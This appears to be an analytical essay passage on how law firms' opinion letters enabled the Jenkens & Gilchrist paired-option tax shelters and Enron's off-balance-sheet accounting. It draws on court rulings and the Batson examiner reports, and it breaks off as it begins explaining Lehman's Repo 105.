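The board may also have known less about Daugerdas than it should have. In 1994 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had forced him out after discovering that he had directed a $560,000 shelter fee to a company owned by a man named Smith. Daugerdas claimed that Smith had done an economic analysis, but Smith was a college friend who had passed almost all of the money back to him. Andersen let Daugerdas resign quietly, and he moved to the law firm Altheimer & Gray before joining Jenkens.

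The Justice Department's *Government Recommends Minimum 20-Year Sentence for Daugerdas* (2014) describes these events and Daugerdas's pay at Jenkens. The memo is advocacy, but the judge overruled all of Daugerdas's objections to the facts behind it. Under his agreement with Jenkens, he received half of the fees he brought in each year between $1 million and $5 million, and 70 percent of everything above that. Once his fees for the year had passed $5 million, turning away a client with a $1 million fee would have cost him $700,000 and the firm $300,000.

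The firm paid him $19.3 million for 1999, $50.3 million for 2000 and $20.0 million for 2001. If the formula accounts for all of his pay in 2000, his practice earned about $74 million in fees that year. That was roughly twelve times what he had promised, so the board had judged the risk of a much smaller business.

Under this arrangement, he received only 50 percent of the fees on deals that his colleagues Donna Guerin and Erwin Mayer brought in, so he and Guerin secretly agreed to credit some of her deals to him. That raised his share of the fees on those deals to 70 percent and cut the firm's from 50 percent to 30. He then decided how much to pay Guerin, though the firm was supposed to decide that.

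### How the paired options worked

The team's most lucrative product went by several names. Ernst & Young sold a version called COBRA, for Currency Options Bring Reward Alternatives, and Jenkens called another version BEDS. They belonged to a family of shelters known as "Son of BOSS", after an earlier scheme. BLIPS, a related shelter, used a loan instead of options.

Suppose a client wants a $20 million loss:

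1. He buys an option on the euro from a bank for $20 million and sells the bank a nearly identical option for $19.8 million. The bank nets the two prices and collects only $200,000.
2. He puts both options, and $100,000 of foreign currency, into a partnership. He counts the full $20 million price of the bought option in his tax basis, and subtracts nothing for the obligation on the sold one.
3. The options expire a few weeks later. In the usual case he loses his $200,000.
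4. The partnership dissolves and hands him the currency. His inflated basis in the partnership now attaches to the currency, so when he sells it for $100,000 he reports a huge loss.

He claims a total loss of about $20 million but is only $200,000 poorer, before fees. If he had subtracted the $19.8 million obligation in the second step, his tax loss would have matched his real loss.

A client could also use the extra basis to shrink a gain directly. According to the U.S. Court of Federal Claims in *Stobie Creek Investments, LLC v. United States* (2008), the Welles family of Ohio, who made front doors, did this in 2000 when they sold half their stake in the family company. Their companies bought options for a stated $204,575,000 and sold others for almost as much, so the net payment was only $2,045,750, or 1 percent. They put the options and their shares into a partnership, and the shares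 ended up with the inflated basis. The sale yielded over $211 million, and the plan was to report a gain of just over $5.4 million. At the 20 percent tax rate then in force for long-term gains, an extra $204.6 million of basis would cut the tax by about $41 million.

These were digital options, which pay either a fixed sum or nothing. The family's bought euro option paid out if the euro was above $0.9912 on April 17, and their sold one required them to pay if it was above $0.9914. For Jeffrey Welles, the family's investment adviser, the euro pair could end in three ways:

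| Euro on the closing date | Result for Jeffrey Welles |
|---|---|
| Below $0.9912 | Loses $96,625 |
| Above $0.9914 | Gains $96,625 |
| Between the two | Gains $19,228,375 |

He also had a matching pair of options on the Swiss franc. The jackpot payout let the lawyers describe the trade as an investment with an enormous possible profit, but he would receive it only if the euro landed within a fiftieth of a cent. Both pairs expired worthless.

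The possible profit looks even worse after fees. The family's lawyers charged about $6.1 million, which was 3 percent of the sheltered gain. If both pairs had finished above their upper levels, the family would have doubled its $2 million and still been about $4.1 million behind, so without the tax saving, only the jackpot could have made the deal worthwhile. The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit said in *United States v. Daugerdas* (2016) that, before fees, clients of this shelter had between a 4.6 and a 37.6 percent chance of doubling their money and otherwise lost all of it. Even at the top of that range, a client would get back an average of about 75 cents for each dollar he put in.

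The family's preparations also suggest that tax was their main concern. Nine days before they bought the options, a lawyer for the family sent Guerin and the broker a list of the capital gain each family member expected.

### The legal argument

As with BLIPS, the tax claim depended on what section 752 of the tax code counts as a liability when a partner works out his basis. Daugerdas's team argued that the sold option was not a liability, because the client would owe nothing unless the exchange rate crossed a certain level. In the summary the Welleses received, the firm wrote that this treatment was more likely than not correct.

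The argument had some support in *Helmer v. Commissioner*, a 1975 Tax Court case. The taxpayers wanted to count a partnership's obligations under an option as a liability, which would have raised their basis. The IRS successfully argued that the obligations were too contingent to count. Daugerdas later portrayed himself as an aggressive lawyer who had used the IRS's own arguments against it, which was accurate on this narrow point.

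The weakness is that the client treated two halves of one trade differently. He counted the full price of the option he bought, although the bank never collected it, and ignored the option he sold because it might never come due. But the bought option might never pay out either, and in nearly every case where it did, he would owe almost all of the money back.

Courts rejected the shelters on two grounds. In *Kornman* (2008), which involved a version that used borrowed Treasury notes instead of options, a federal appeals court held that the obligation to return the notes did count as a liability. Other courts relied on economic substance. In one options case, each of several brothers had claimed a $14.9 million loss on a commitment of $225,002. According to the decision, excerpted in Tax Notes, moving the options into a partnership added cost and burden without increasing their value or profitability,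 but the tax benefits depended on that step.

Taxpayers won once, in April 2008, when a federal judge in Colorado ruled for a client with a similar options shelter in *Sala v. United States*, though an appeals court reversed the decision two years later. Because a judge had once accepted such a shelter, someone who defended the section 752 argument in 1999 was not necessarily lying. But the opinions also depended on the client having a genuine hope of profit, which no precedent could establish.

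Jared Blanchard of Ernst & Young identified legal flaws in COBRA early on, according to the sentencing memo, and Daugerdas was the main person at Jenkens who decided to reject his points.

### Writing the letters

Jenkens usually charged 3 to 6 percent of the loss or extra basis that the client wanted, not of the tax saved. The Welleses' fee was 3 percent of their gain, or about 15 percent of the tax at stake. Jenkens took two-thirds of it, and the rest went to Shumaker, Loop & Kendrick, the family's longstanding law firm, which had introduced them to Jenkens.

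In its engagement letter of February 2001, Jenkens described its share as "a fixed fee" of $4,091,500, which was exactly 2 percent of the options' stated price of $204,575,000. The letter also required the clients to acknowledge that they had seen a draft of the opinion and that it "meets your expectations and needs". The final opinion letter was dated earlier, January 2, 2001. By then the options had been worthless for more than eight months.

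Prosecutors described the production of the letters as an assembly line. Lawyers and paralegals produced them from templates, and Daugerdas often reviewed and signed them. When the Welleses were considering the shelter, their lawyer showed them a redacted opinion for another client. That client had used Treasury securities instead of currency options, but the Welleses could expect the same legal conclusion. Although no document shows how much wording the letters shared, the most important copied passages were the factual representations.

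Like KPMG, Jenkens wrote the client's motives into the opinion letter. In its letter to Jeffrey Welles, the firm stated that he had bought the options for "substantial nontax business reasons", including profit, and had put them in a partnership partly to diversify risk. Welles testified that he believed these statements. Several other clients testified at Daugerdas's trial that they had never made the representations in their letters. They said the representations were false, because they had known little about the transactions and had only wanted to reduce their taxes.

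Another sentence in the Welles letter allowed each person involved to believe that a careful analysis existed without having to produce it. The firm wrote that it had "been informed" of an objective analysis showing a substantial probability of profit. Welles had never told Jenkens about one, and he assumed that someone else had done it. Thomas Cotter, a tax partner at Shumaker, asked a colleague, came to believe that it was from the broker or somebody at Deutsche Bank, which sold the options, and did not inquire further.

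The IRS (2007) estimated that the firm's advice affected about 1,400 investors. That is the closest figure to a count of the clients who received letters, though some may have received more than one. In a later case, government lawyers said that thousands of people had been offered similar shelters.

### After the IRS notice

The IRS notice that condemned BLIPS also described a shelter built from paired options. When the notice was released in August 2000 (it was formally published the next month), the Welleses had made their trades but had not yet filed their returns or received their final opinion.

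Two tax lawyers at Shumaker wrote a memo arguing that the notice probably did not cover the family's transaction. David Waterman, the partner closest to the family, read the draft and wrote "B.S." beside a claim that the strategy was intended to earn a pre-tax profit far above the tax savings. He wrote "looks like us" next to the description of the options shelter in the notice, and "I wouldn't count on this" next to his colleagues' reasons for thinking the notice didn't apply.

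Waterman then arranged a conference call with Guerin. By his account, which the court found plausible, she told the family that the firm's opinion committee had considered the notice and would stand by the opinion. She argued that the notice dealt with shelters that generated losses, not those that raised basis, that it did not change the legal principles, and that the family had already completed its transaction. When asked whether she was sure, she said "we're not about to commit malpractice". Waterman was comforted that a committee had made the decision.

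He had good instincts about the shelter but was in a poor position to act on them. In January he told the family that he would do the deal in their position, but in March he wrote that his firm was not recommending it. He later offered to waive most of the firm's $2,045,750 share of the fee. The firm kept all but $150,000, which it gave to charity. The judge wrote that Shumaker was "a broker for J&G's strategy".

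Daugerdas's team at Jenkens responded to the notice by developing new products. One of these, Swaps, replaced the options with a different contract. About 60 clients took part, and two made a profit, which for one of them was a single dollar. Daugerdas admitted to one client that a profit would come "only if all the moons were lined up", and advised him to focus on his profit motive if the IRS audited him. A junior lawyer warned Daugerdas that a practical problem with another product, HOMER, would stop any client from making a profit. Daugerdas went ahead anyway, and the firm issued letters stating that some of the trades had a reasonable possibility of profit.

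The team also backdated trades. In 2001 a Swaps client named Michael Toporek asked for $1.3 million in ordinary losses and $700,000 in capital losses, but Jenkens reversed the amounts. After discovering the mistake in March 2002, the lawyers had the broker make corrective trades in April and date them December 28, 2001. Daugerdas then sent Toporek's accountant a revised opinion and asked for the old one back. Uncertainty in the law on economic substance could not excuse the backdating, because the lawyers knew the trades had been made in April.

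### The end of the firm and the convictions

Clients began suing in 2002, and Jenkens effectively shut down the shelter practice in about 2003. The firm shrank from 605 lawyers in 2001 to 208 in February 2007. In March 2007 it signed a non-prosecution agreement with the Justice Department (2007), which agreed not to charge the firm if it cooperated. In a statement accompanying the agreement, Jenkens said it believed that some of its lawyers had sold "fraudulent tax shelters, with fraudulent tax opinions". It also admitted that the people overseeing the Chicago practice had put "unwarranted trust" in the lawyers there and failed to control them, and that this trust had led the firm to defend the opinions publicly.

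Jenkens agreed it was liable for a $76 million IRS penalty for promoting the shelters and for breaking the rules on registering them and handing over client lists. It then closed, though most of its lawyers had nothing to do with the shelters.

Prosecutors charged Daugerdas and six others in 2009. A jury convicted him in 2011, but the judge ordered a new trial because a juror had lied about her background, and a second jury convicted him in October 2013. Judge William Pauley sentenced him to 15 years in prison in June 2014, according to the Justice Department's *Former Jenkens & Gilchrist Attorney Sentenced In Manhattan Federal Court* (2014). He also ordered Daugerdas to forfeit $164.7 million and pay $371 million in restitution. Daugerdas had personally made over $95 million from the shelters.

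The prosecutors' totals cover his work at all three firms:

| Shelter | False deductions or benefits | Tax lost |
|---|---|---|
| Short sale of Treasury notes | $2.38 billion | $487 million |
| Paired options | $3.86 billion | $954 million |
| Swaps | $402 million | $88 million |
| HOMER | $429 million | $93 million |
| Total | $7.08 billion | $1.63 billion |

The jury convicted Daugerdas on four counts of helping clients evade tax and acquitted him on the other six. All four convictions involved clients whose trades his team had backdated, so the verdict was not a clear ruling on the opinion letters. Daugerdas argued that the jury had convicted him only of backdating. The trial judge disagreed, since the jury had also found him guilty of a much broader conspiracy. The Second Circuit held that there was enough evidence that he knew the Swaps deals had no economic substance.

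His beliefs in earlier years are less clear. He used the shelters himself and paid no income tax on more than $79 million between 1999 and 2001. A lawyer who trusted his own opinions might do that, but so might one who expected never to be audited. Guerin pleaded guilty and was sentenced to eight years. The ABA Journal's *Former Jenkens & Gilchrist Partner Takes Plea in Tax Shelter Opinions Case* reports that when the judge asked whether she had known she was acting illegally in helping to draft the opinions, she answered, "I came to that understanding over time". A defendant has reason to soften her account, but hers is believable for someone who signed similar letters for years while the evidence against them grew.

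### A client whose letter worked

David Jump, a St. Louis businessman, first went to Erwin Mayer for estate planning in 1996, on his banker's advice. Two years later, barges broke loose from one of his towboats and hit a floating casino with 2,000 people aboard. The accident nearly became a disaster, and the claims from one would have far exceeded his insurance. Jump asked Mayer to reorganise his companies so that an accident with the boats could not ruin the rest of the business.

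Mayer did this, and included a shelter in the plan. Two of Jump's companies borrowed Treasury notes and sold them for about $30 million. They transferred the cash to a new company, American Boat, along with the obligation to buy the notes back. American Boat bought them back two days later. The trades lost $15,213.86, but because Jump counted the cash and ignored the obligation, the tax basis of his 18 towboats rose from $3.3 million to $31.6 million. He could then claim much larger depreciation deductions and report smaller gains when he sold the boats. Mayer, who had by then moved to Jenkens, wrote him an opinion letter.

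The IRS disallowed the tax benefits and Jump's company did not contest this on appeal. It did contest a penalty of 40 percent of the $1.26 million underpayment, or about $504,000. In 2009 the appeals court agreed that Jump had reasonably relied on Mayer's advice. The opinion, in FindLaw's *American Boat Company, LLC v. United States*, gives several reasons:

- Jump had gone to Mayer for legitimate help, and nobody had marketed a shelter to him.
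- He paid a flat fee that also covered a real reorganisation, and not a percentage of the tax benefit.
- He had no reason in 1998 to know that Mayer's firm was selling similar deals to others.
- Two accounting firms saw the tax treatment and raised no objection, and one of them, Deloitte, told him it had used the same strategy for other clients.

The government argued that Jump must have known the trades were not meant to make money. The appeals judges agreed that a profit had been "unlikely at best", but the trial judge had heard Jump testify and believed he thought he might make one. An appeals court overturns such a finding only for clear error. The judges called it a close case and said they might have decided it differently themselves.

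*Economic Substance in Tax Crimes* (2009), from the tax-law blog Federal Tax Crimes, describes Jump's letter as essentially like the other Son of BOSS opinions. The Welleses had a letter from the same firm and still had to pay penalties, in part because they knew that their advisers were earning a percentage of the sheltered gain. The cases differed in what the clients knew about their advisers, and a client who knew very little about how Jenkens produced its opinions was in a better position to rely on one.

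## Enron's law firms: opinions that left out the question that mattered

Enron was an energy trading company in Houston, and in 2001 *Fortune* ranked it the seventh-largest company in the United States. The shelter clients wanted opinion letters to protect themselves from the IRS, but Enron needed many of its letters for its auditor, Arthur Andersen, so that it could report money raised from banks as proceeds from asset sales.

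On November 19, 2001, Enron published accounts showing $13.0 billion of debt. The same day, its executives told a meeting of bankers that it owed $38.1 billion on a fuller count. About $14 billion of the difference came from deals with special purpose entities. Enron filed for bankruptcy less than two weeks later.

Neal Batson, an Atlanta lawyer, investigated these deals as the bankruptcy court's examiner. *Final Report of Neal Batson, Court-Appointed Examiner* (Batson, 2003), the last of his four reports, covers the lawyers' role. Batson asked whether there was enough evidence for a claim against a law firm to go to a fact-finder, usually a jury, even if other evidence pointed the other way. He concluded that there was for two of Enron's outside firms, Vinson & Elkins and Andrews & Kurth, but he did not decide whether any firm was liable.

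### Selling an asset and keeping the risk

Batson named the most relevant deals after FAS 140, the American accounting standard for transfers of financial assets. Enron reported them as sales, but Batson wrote that they were in substance short-term loans against assets that were hard to sell.

In December 2000 Enron used one of these deals, Bacchus, to report a profit on its pulp and paper trading business. Batson, in *Appendix D (Role of Citigroup and its Affiliates)*, a part of his third report, describes how the bank Citigroup financed it:

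1. Enron transferred the business to a special purpose entity.
2. Citigroup lent the entity $194 million and bought $6 million of equity in it, which together paid for the business.
3. Enron guaranteed the loan through a total return swap. Under this kind of contract, Enron promised to cover the principal and interest on the debt, and in return it kept nearly all the benefit if the asset did well.
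4. Enron recorded a $112 million gain on the sale.

If the full $200 million counted as the sale price, Enron must have valued the business on its books at about $88 million beforehand. If Enron had treated the money as a loan, it would have reported no gain and $200 million more debt. Its net income for 2000 was $979 million.

If the business later turned out to be worth only $150 million, Enron would have to make up the missing $44 million so that Citigroup got its $194 million loan back, leaving interest aside. If it turned out to be worth $250 million, Enron would get most of the extra $50 million. A company that had really sold the business would not gain or lose in either case.

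The $6 million of equity was meant to satisfy a separate accounting rule. To keep a special purpose entity off its balance sheet, Enron needed an independent investor to put at least 3 percent of the entity's capital at risk. Citigroup's $6 million was exactly 3 percent of $200 million, but Enron had orally assured the bank that it would support that money too. Batson found evidence that Citigroup knew this assurance ruled out the accounting Enron wanted.

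Andersen accountants told Batson's team that they had not known about such side agreements and would not have approved the accounting if they had. Batson thought a jury could believe them and still find that Andersen had overlooked obvious warning signs.

The asset transfers were one of six techniques that Enron used to improve its accounts. Batson calculated that the six together produced 96 percent of Enron's reported net income in 2000 and let it report $10.2 billion of debt instead of $22.1 billion.

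### The opinion Andersen needed and the one it sometimes got

Andersen could check for itself whether an outside investor had put up 3 percent, but it relied on lawyers to judge whether Enron's creditors could reach the assets in a bankruptcy. Enron had to give Andersen two legal opinions from its outside lawyers before Andersen would sign off (Koniak 2003, *Corporate Fraud*, citing Batson's first report).

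The lawyers' opinions in these deals addressed two risks. A bankruptcy judge might decide that the transfer was really a loan, or might merge the special purpose entity with Enron and use the entity's assets to pay Enron's creditors. Lawyers call the second outcome substantive consolidation.

Koniak, a law professor at Boston University, was answering people who said that Enron's lawyers had merely followed the accountants' advice. Her article is a polemic, and she was certain that many of Enron's deals were fraudulent well before any court had ruled on them. But the requirement for two opinions supports her view of the lawyers' role, since the accountants were waiting for the lawyers.

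A true-sale opinion would have dealt with the first risk directly, but in some deals Vinson & Elkins supplied a true-issuance opinion instead. Suppose Enron puts a power plant into a new company, which issues an ownership interest to a special purpose entity in exchange for a bank's cash. In a true-issuance opinion, a lawyer concludes that the new company validly issued the interest, so the entity really holds it. For a true-sale opinion, the lawyer would have to go further and conclude that Enron had really sold the asset.

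The first conclusion can be right even if the second is wrong, because the entity might hold a valid interest while Enron still controlled the plant, guaranteed the bank's money and kept the profits. ABA Journal's *Enron Lawyers in the Hot Seat* describes the true-sale opinion as the more rigorous of the two, and reports that Vinson & Elkins sometimes gave the narrower opinion despite questions about whether it could support the accounting.

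Enron's bankruptcy made it matter in practice whether the deals were true sales. In his first report, Batson examined six deals with special purpose entities and concluded that a court might treat any of them as loans, though the case was stronger for some than for others. He thought at least five were probably not true sales. If courts treated all six as loans, about $500 million of assets would go to Enron's creditors. His second report covered many more deals and raised the figure to between $1.7 billion and $2.1 billion.

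### Batson's case against Vinson & Elkins

Vinson & Elkins was Enron's main outside law firm and worked on about 66 of its special purpose entity deals between 1997 and the bankruptcy. Batson thought a jury could find the firm liable for its true-issuance opinions because of what it knew when it delivered them:

- the opinions did not address the critical issues under the accounting standard, as the firm itself understood those issues;
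- Andersen was using the opinions to support Enron's financial reporting;
- the deals were significant to Enron's earnings.

Every sentence in such a letter could be true, but Andersen needed an answer to a different question. According to Batson, the law firm knew this and kept delivering the letters. Lawyers often write narrow opinions, and there is nothing wrong with concluding that a company validly issued an interest if that is what the reader wants to know.

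Andersen's part in this is harder to excuse than it first appears, because its accountants worked with the standard constantly. Anyone who compared the opinion with the standard could have seen that the opinion covered less than the standard required. Both firms could have noticed the omission, but each could also assume that the other was responsible for fixing it.

The Sundance Industrial deal involved a full true-sale opinion. In June 2001 Enron was moving its forest products business, along with more than $375 million of debt, into a partnership that it hoped to keep off its balance sheet. Citigroup agreed to put $28.5 million in cash into the partnership. Shortly before closing, it agreed to use $20 million of that money to buy a 0.01 percent interest in an Enron entity. Citigroup immediately contributed the interest to the partnership, and Enron booked the $20 million as a gain.

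If the interest was an ordinary proportional share, that price valued the whole entity at $200 billion. The interest may have carried special rights that made it worth more than a proportional share, but Batson found that Citigroup had no business purpose for owning it. Vinson & Elkins delivered the true-sale opinion even though, according to Batson, it knew that such an opinion required a valid business purpose and that this part of the deal had none.

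This criticism is more serious than the one about the true-issuance letters, because here the firm gave the conclusion Enron needed despite knowing that an essential condition was missing. But less money was involved, and Batson's evidence about what the firm knew was never tested at trial.

Besides opinions about sales, Batson's list included tax opinions that helped Enron book income from tax savings it expected years later, and the firm's work on a deal called Nahanni. In that deal, Enron borrowed money in the form of Treasury securities in late 1999, sold the securities before the end of the year, and repaid the loan within about a month. This let it report $500 million of cash flow from operations, equal to about two-fifths of the $1.2 billion it reported for the year. Batson could find no business purpose for the deal other than increasing reported cash flow.

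### Andrews & Kurth and the plan to repay early

Andrews & Kurth became Enron's preferred firm for the asset transfers. Between November 1998 and October 2001 it worked on 28 of them and delivered at least 24 opinions, on true sale or true issuance and on substantive consolidation. It also helped Enron unwind 15 of the 28 by repaying the financing early.

A plan to repay early is a problem for a true-sale opinion. If a company takes a bank's money, hands over an asset, and intends from the start to repay the money and take the asset back, the arrangement looks a lot like a secured loan. The contracts in these deals provided for an auction of the asset, which made it look as though a third party might end up owning it.

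The firm had reason to doubt this from its first deal. In a file note from November 1998, Danny Sullivan of Andrews & Kurth recorded that an Enron lawyer wanted to leave the auction out of a consent document. Sullivan said that was fine as long as Enron was absolutely confident it would never in practice sell to a third party, and the Enron lawyer confirmed that it was.

In December 1999, while a deal called Discovery was closing, Enron was thinking of repaying the financing during the first two months of 2000 and selling the asset to someone else. Two of the firm's lawyers working on the closing asked Enron whether this would jeopardise the accounting, and whether it mattered if Enron already intended to do it when it signed. Batson found no evidence that they got an answer. He thought the firm had regarded this as a question for the accountants, when it called for a legal conclusion.

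The most damaging document is a May 2001 memo from Bill Bowes of Enron to Tom Popplewell of Andrews & Kurth. Bowes described the tax treatment of these deals and asked whether his description was accurate. He wrote that the auction would happen only if Enron did not repay early. Early repayment was always the planned exit, he said, and with one exception that he knew of, the deals had ended that way. But the plan was not written into any deal document, he added, and "cannot be for financial accounting and legal opinion purposes". Popplewell sent back the firm's comments two days later.

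Bowes was writing about tax, and his memo should not be read as a confession by the law firm. A company can reserve a right to repay early without having decided to use it. But Bowes described a settled plan to repay early, which everyone had to keep out of the contracts because the lawyers could not have given their opinions if it were included. Lawyers can soundly assume that the contracts contain the whole agreement only if they have no reason to think otherwise. Andrews & Kurth had a reason, because it had just edited Bowes's memo.

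Batson concluded that a jury could find that the firm knew Enron was using the deals to produce misleading accounts and did not intend to give up either control of some of the assets or their risks and rewards.

### What Enron paid the two firms

Batson reported these fees, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Vinson & Elkins | Andrews & Kurth |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 18.6 | 1.0 |
| 1998 | 26.6 | 2.4 |
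| 1999 | 37.8 | 6.7 |
| 2000 | 42.8 | 9.7 |
| 2001 | 36.4 | 9.3 |
| Total | 162.2 | 29.1 |

The Vinson & Elkins figures cover all its work for Enron, much of which had nothing to do with special purpose entities. Batson attributed the Andrews & Kurth fees to the asset transfers, but the 1997 figure must include other work, because the firm didn't handle its first transfer until November 1998. If all the remaining fees came from the 28 deals and their unwinds, the firm earned about $1 million per deal.

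Andrews & Kurth's annual fees from Enron rose almost tenfold in three years. A lawyer there who refused to write an opinion would have put at risk the firm's work on a series of nearly identical deals, each relying on reasoning the firm had accepted in the last. Refusing would also have raised awkward questions about the firm's earlier opinions.

Andersen had even more at stake, since Enron paid it $47.9 million in 2000.

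### The review of Sherron Watkins's warning

In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice president at Enron, sent an anonymous letter about the company's accounting to its chairman, Kenneth Lay. She later identified herself and met with him. She proposed that Enron hire independent lawyers and auditors, but Enron gave the job to its usual law firm, Vinson & Elkins. Watkins had warned against this, writing "Can't use V&E due to conflict" because the firm had provided true-sale opinions on some of the deals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vinson & Elkins’ Turn in the Enron Spotlight*.

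Watkins was particularly worried about the Raptors, special purpose entities meant to protect Enron against falls in the value of its investments. Enron did these deals with LJM2, a partnership run by Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow. The Raptors' ability to pay Enron depended mainly on Enron's own shares, an arrangement that Wincenty Kaminski, Enron's head of research, compared to buying insurance on your house from your wife. The Raptors could therefore protect Enron only while its share price held up.

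*Enron* (Baird and Picker, 2002), a set of teaching materials from the University of Chicago, reprints the law firm's report on the review. Max Hendrick, a Vinson & Elkins partner, addressed it to James Derrick, Enron's general counsel and a former partner in the firm. Hendrick began by stating that he and Derrick had agreed the lawyers would not second-guess Andersen's accounting advice, analyse every transaction in detail, or carry out a full-scale inquiry. They would ask only whether Watkins had raised new facts that justified a wider investigation.

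This was a strange way to investigate a complaint that was largely about accounting. The lawyers interviewed nine people at Enron, including Watkins and Fastow, and two Andersen partners who worked on the Enron audit. They did not interview former employees or anyone outside Enron who had dealt with LJM2. Hendrick reported that Enron and Andersen both considered the accounting "creative and aggressive", but that no one had reason to believe it was technically wrong, although Watkins plainly did think something was wrong. He was referring only to representatives of Enron, which had used the accounting, and Andersen, which had approved it.

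Andersen told the lawyers that two of her allegations would affect the accounting if they were true. The first was a rumour that Fastow and Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's president at the time of the deals, had a handshake agreement that Fastow's partnerships would never lose money. Fastow denied it. The second was that the Raptors had paid LJM2 a cash fee that covered its whole investment plus a profit.

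Fastow and Richard Causey, the chief accounting officer, said the management fees were at most $1 million a year, far too little to do that. But they volunteered that the first trade in each Raptor had been an option on Enron shares, which Enron had settled early on terms that favoured LJM2. As a result, LJM2 had received at least as much as it had invested, so the rumour was close to the truth about the money, even though the fees were not the source. Hendrick recorded this in his report and noted that Andersen was comfortable with it under the accounting rules.

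Batson later found that the first Raptor would provide no protection until LJM2 had received $41 million on its $30 million investment. After that, only Enron stock backed the hedges on $734 million of investments. Enron's officers had not told the board about the payment requirement, and an Enron accountant had apparently concealed it from Andersen. An investigator free to question the accounting would have had good reason to ask what LJM2 still had at risk after it got its money back.

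In a letter dated October 15, 2001, Hendrick concluded that the facts did not warrant a widespread investigation by independent lawyers and auditors, but he warned of "bad cosmetics" and a serious risk of bad publicity and lawsuits. The next day Enron announced $1.01 billion in after-tax charges, of which $544 million came from shutting down the four Raptors.

Batson criticized the review because Vinson & Elkins had not fully disclosed its part in the transactions or its own earlier concerns about them, some of which were similar to Watkins's. Hendrick defended the work in April 2006, testifying at the criminal trial of Lay and Skilling. Herald-Standard's *Outside law firm probed complaints* reports that he said the lawyers had taken the job seriously, and that Watkins had accused the firm of lying when it found the accounting appropriate. His letter was more careful than that, because it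 gave no opinion of his own on the accounting. It could therefore reassure a reader even though no one had checked the part that mattered most.

### The firms' defence and what became of the claims

Vinson & Elkins had to defend itself in public well before Batson reported on it. At a hearing in March 2002, subcommittee chairman James Greenwood accused Enron's legal advisers of a pattern of "neglect and avoidance" and wanted to know who had decided to limit the Watkins review so severely (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *The Financial Collapse of Enron*, 2002).

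Joseph Dilg, the firm's managing partner, answered that lawyers may properly advise on a transaction and give the opinions it requires if it is legal and the right people in the company have approved it. He said that lawyers who do this are not approving the client's business decision.

That is a fair description of most corporate legal work. Clients are entitled to make bad deals, and a law firm that vetoed them would soon lose its clients. This defense is a good answer to anyone who blames the lawyers only for working on deals that later looked foolish. It is a much weaker answer to the charge about the true-issuance opinions, which concerns what the firm knew about Andersen's use of its letters. It doesn't help with Sundance at all if Batson was right that the opinion depended on a business purpose the firm knew was missing.

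After Batson's final report, John Villa, a lawyer for Vinson & Elkins, told the ABA Journal that the examiner had not found malpractice, only claims that a jury could hear. The firm had also given Batson supporting opinions from law professors and practitioners. Paul Coggins, representing Andrews & Kurth, called his client's work exceptional and said the criticisms fell "well short of proof". Both firms denied knowing of wrongdoing by Enron's officers.

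The law firms had another possible defence, which had little to do with the quality of their work. Any malpractice claim belonged to Enron, and Enron's own officers had taken part in the wrongdoing. The firms could argue that the officers' conduct counted as Enron's. Worse conduct by the officers would therefore strengthen the firms' argument that Enron was more to blame than its lawyers and should recover little or nothing.

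Federal law did not let private investors sue a firm merely for helping someone else commit securities fraud, so Enron's shareholders had to show that the law firms had committed fraud themselves. In December 2002 a federal judge in Houston allowed the shareholders' securities fraud claims against Vinson & Elkins to proceed but dismissed those against Kirkland & Ellis, a Chicago firm that had represented many of the Enron-related partnerships, according to FindLaw's *The Recent Opinion in the Enron Shareholders Suit*.

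In the passage Koniak quotes, the judge accepted that Kirkland might have had significant conflicts of interest and broken ethical rules. But Kirkland had written its documents for private transactions and had not worked on Enron's public filings, and the shareholders did not allege that its opinion letters had ever reached them. On this reasoning, a firm that wrote only private opinion letters faced little risk from investor lawsuits, even if the company's accounts depended on those letters.

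No jury decided whether Enron's law firms were liable. Vinson & Elkins agreed in 2006 to settle with Enron's bankruptcy estate for $30 million, a little under a fifth of what Enron had paid the firm over five years.

### Batson's two explanations

Batson ended by asking how so many professionals had failed to stop what was happening. He offered two tentative explanations for the lawyers' failure. The first was that some of them treated Enron's officers as the client, when they owed their duties to the company.

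A company can speak to its lawyers only through people, and, as Batson told the ABA Journal, those people hire and fire the lawyers and set their pay. Usually a lawyer serves the company by doing what its officers ask. But the Texas rules of the time required a lawyer to take reasonable steps to protect the company if the lawyer knew that an officer was breaking a legal duty to it, the violation was likely to cause it substantial harm, and the matter fell within the lawyer's work for the company. Those steps could include going to the board, an idea that federal rules for lawyers adopted after Enron's collapse.

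The best example is how much Fastow had earned from his partnerships. In January 2001 Jordan Mintz, an in-house lawyer at Enron, wrote to colleagues and to Ronald Astin of Vinson & Elkins about what Enron had to tell shareholders. Fastow believed Skilling would shut the partnerships down if he knew how much Fastow had made from one of the deals, and Mintz thought Fastow might be right. Mintz wrote that they needed to be "creative" to avoid a stark disclosure.

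If the company was the client, this was a reason to tell Skilling and the board immediately. The lawyers instead looked for a way to leave the figure out. Batson reported that Vinson & Elkins advised on the omission without knowing the figure, although the firm knew that Fastow wanted to keep the figure from the board.

Batson's second explanation was that some lawyers saw themselves as implementers rather than counsellors. They answered the narrow question they were asked, or wrote up a decision someone else had made, and did not take their doubts to anyone who could act on them. For example, when the board considered letting Fastow run the first of his partnerships, Derrick advised it on whether Enron's code of ethics applied and whether the board could waive it. He does not seem to have discussed the risks or how to reduce them.

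Robert Rasmussen, a law professor at Vanderbilt, told the ABA Journal that lawyers can assume a deal must be all right because the accountants have approved it, while the accountants assume the same because the lawyers have. The true-issuance opinions and the Watkins review both fit that description well.

The explanation fits Andrews & Kurth less well. A lawyer who saw only one part of a deal might not realise that Enron meant to take the asset back, but this firm had commented on a written description of the plan and helped carry it out 15 times.

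## Linklaters and Lehman's Repo 105: an English-law opinion used for American accounts

Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank, collapsed in September 2008 in the largest bankruptcy in American history. At the end of each of the last three quarters for which it filed accounts, it used a transaction called Repo 105 to take between $38 billion and $51 billion of securities off its balance sheet, usually for seven to ten days. This required a true-sale opinion, which Lehman got from Linklaters, a large London law firm.

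Linklaters gave a full true-sale opinion under English law. The opinion may well have been right, but Lehman used it for accounts prepared under American rules. In Enron's case, by contrast, the lawyers had sometimes answered a narrower question than the auditor was asking.

### From an ordinary repo to Repo 105

In an ordinary repo, a bank gives a lender securities in return for cash and agrees to buy them back a few days later, with interest. Investment banks use repos every day to finance the securities they hold. The lender usually wants securities worth slightly more than the cash, and the difference is called the haircut. For safe government bonds it was about 2 percent, so Lehman would hand over roughly $102 of bonds for $100 in cash.

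Accountants normally treat this as a loan. The bonds stay on the bank's balance sheet, and its cash and debt both go up by $100.

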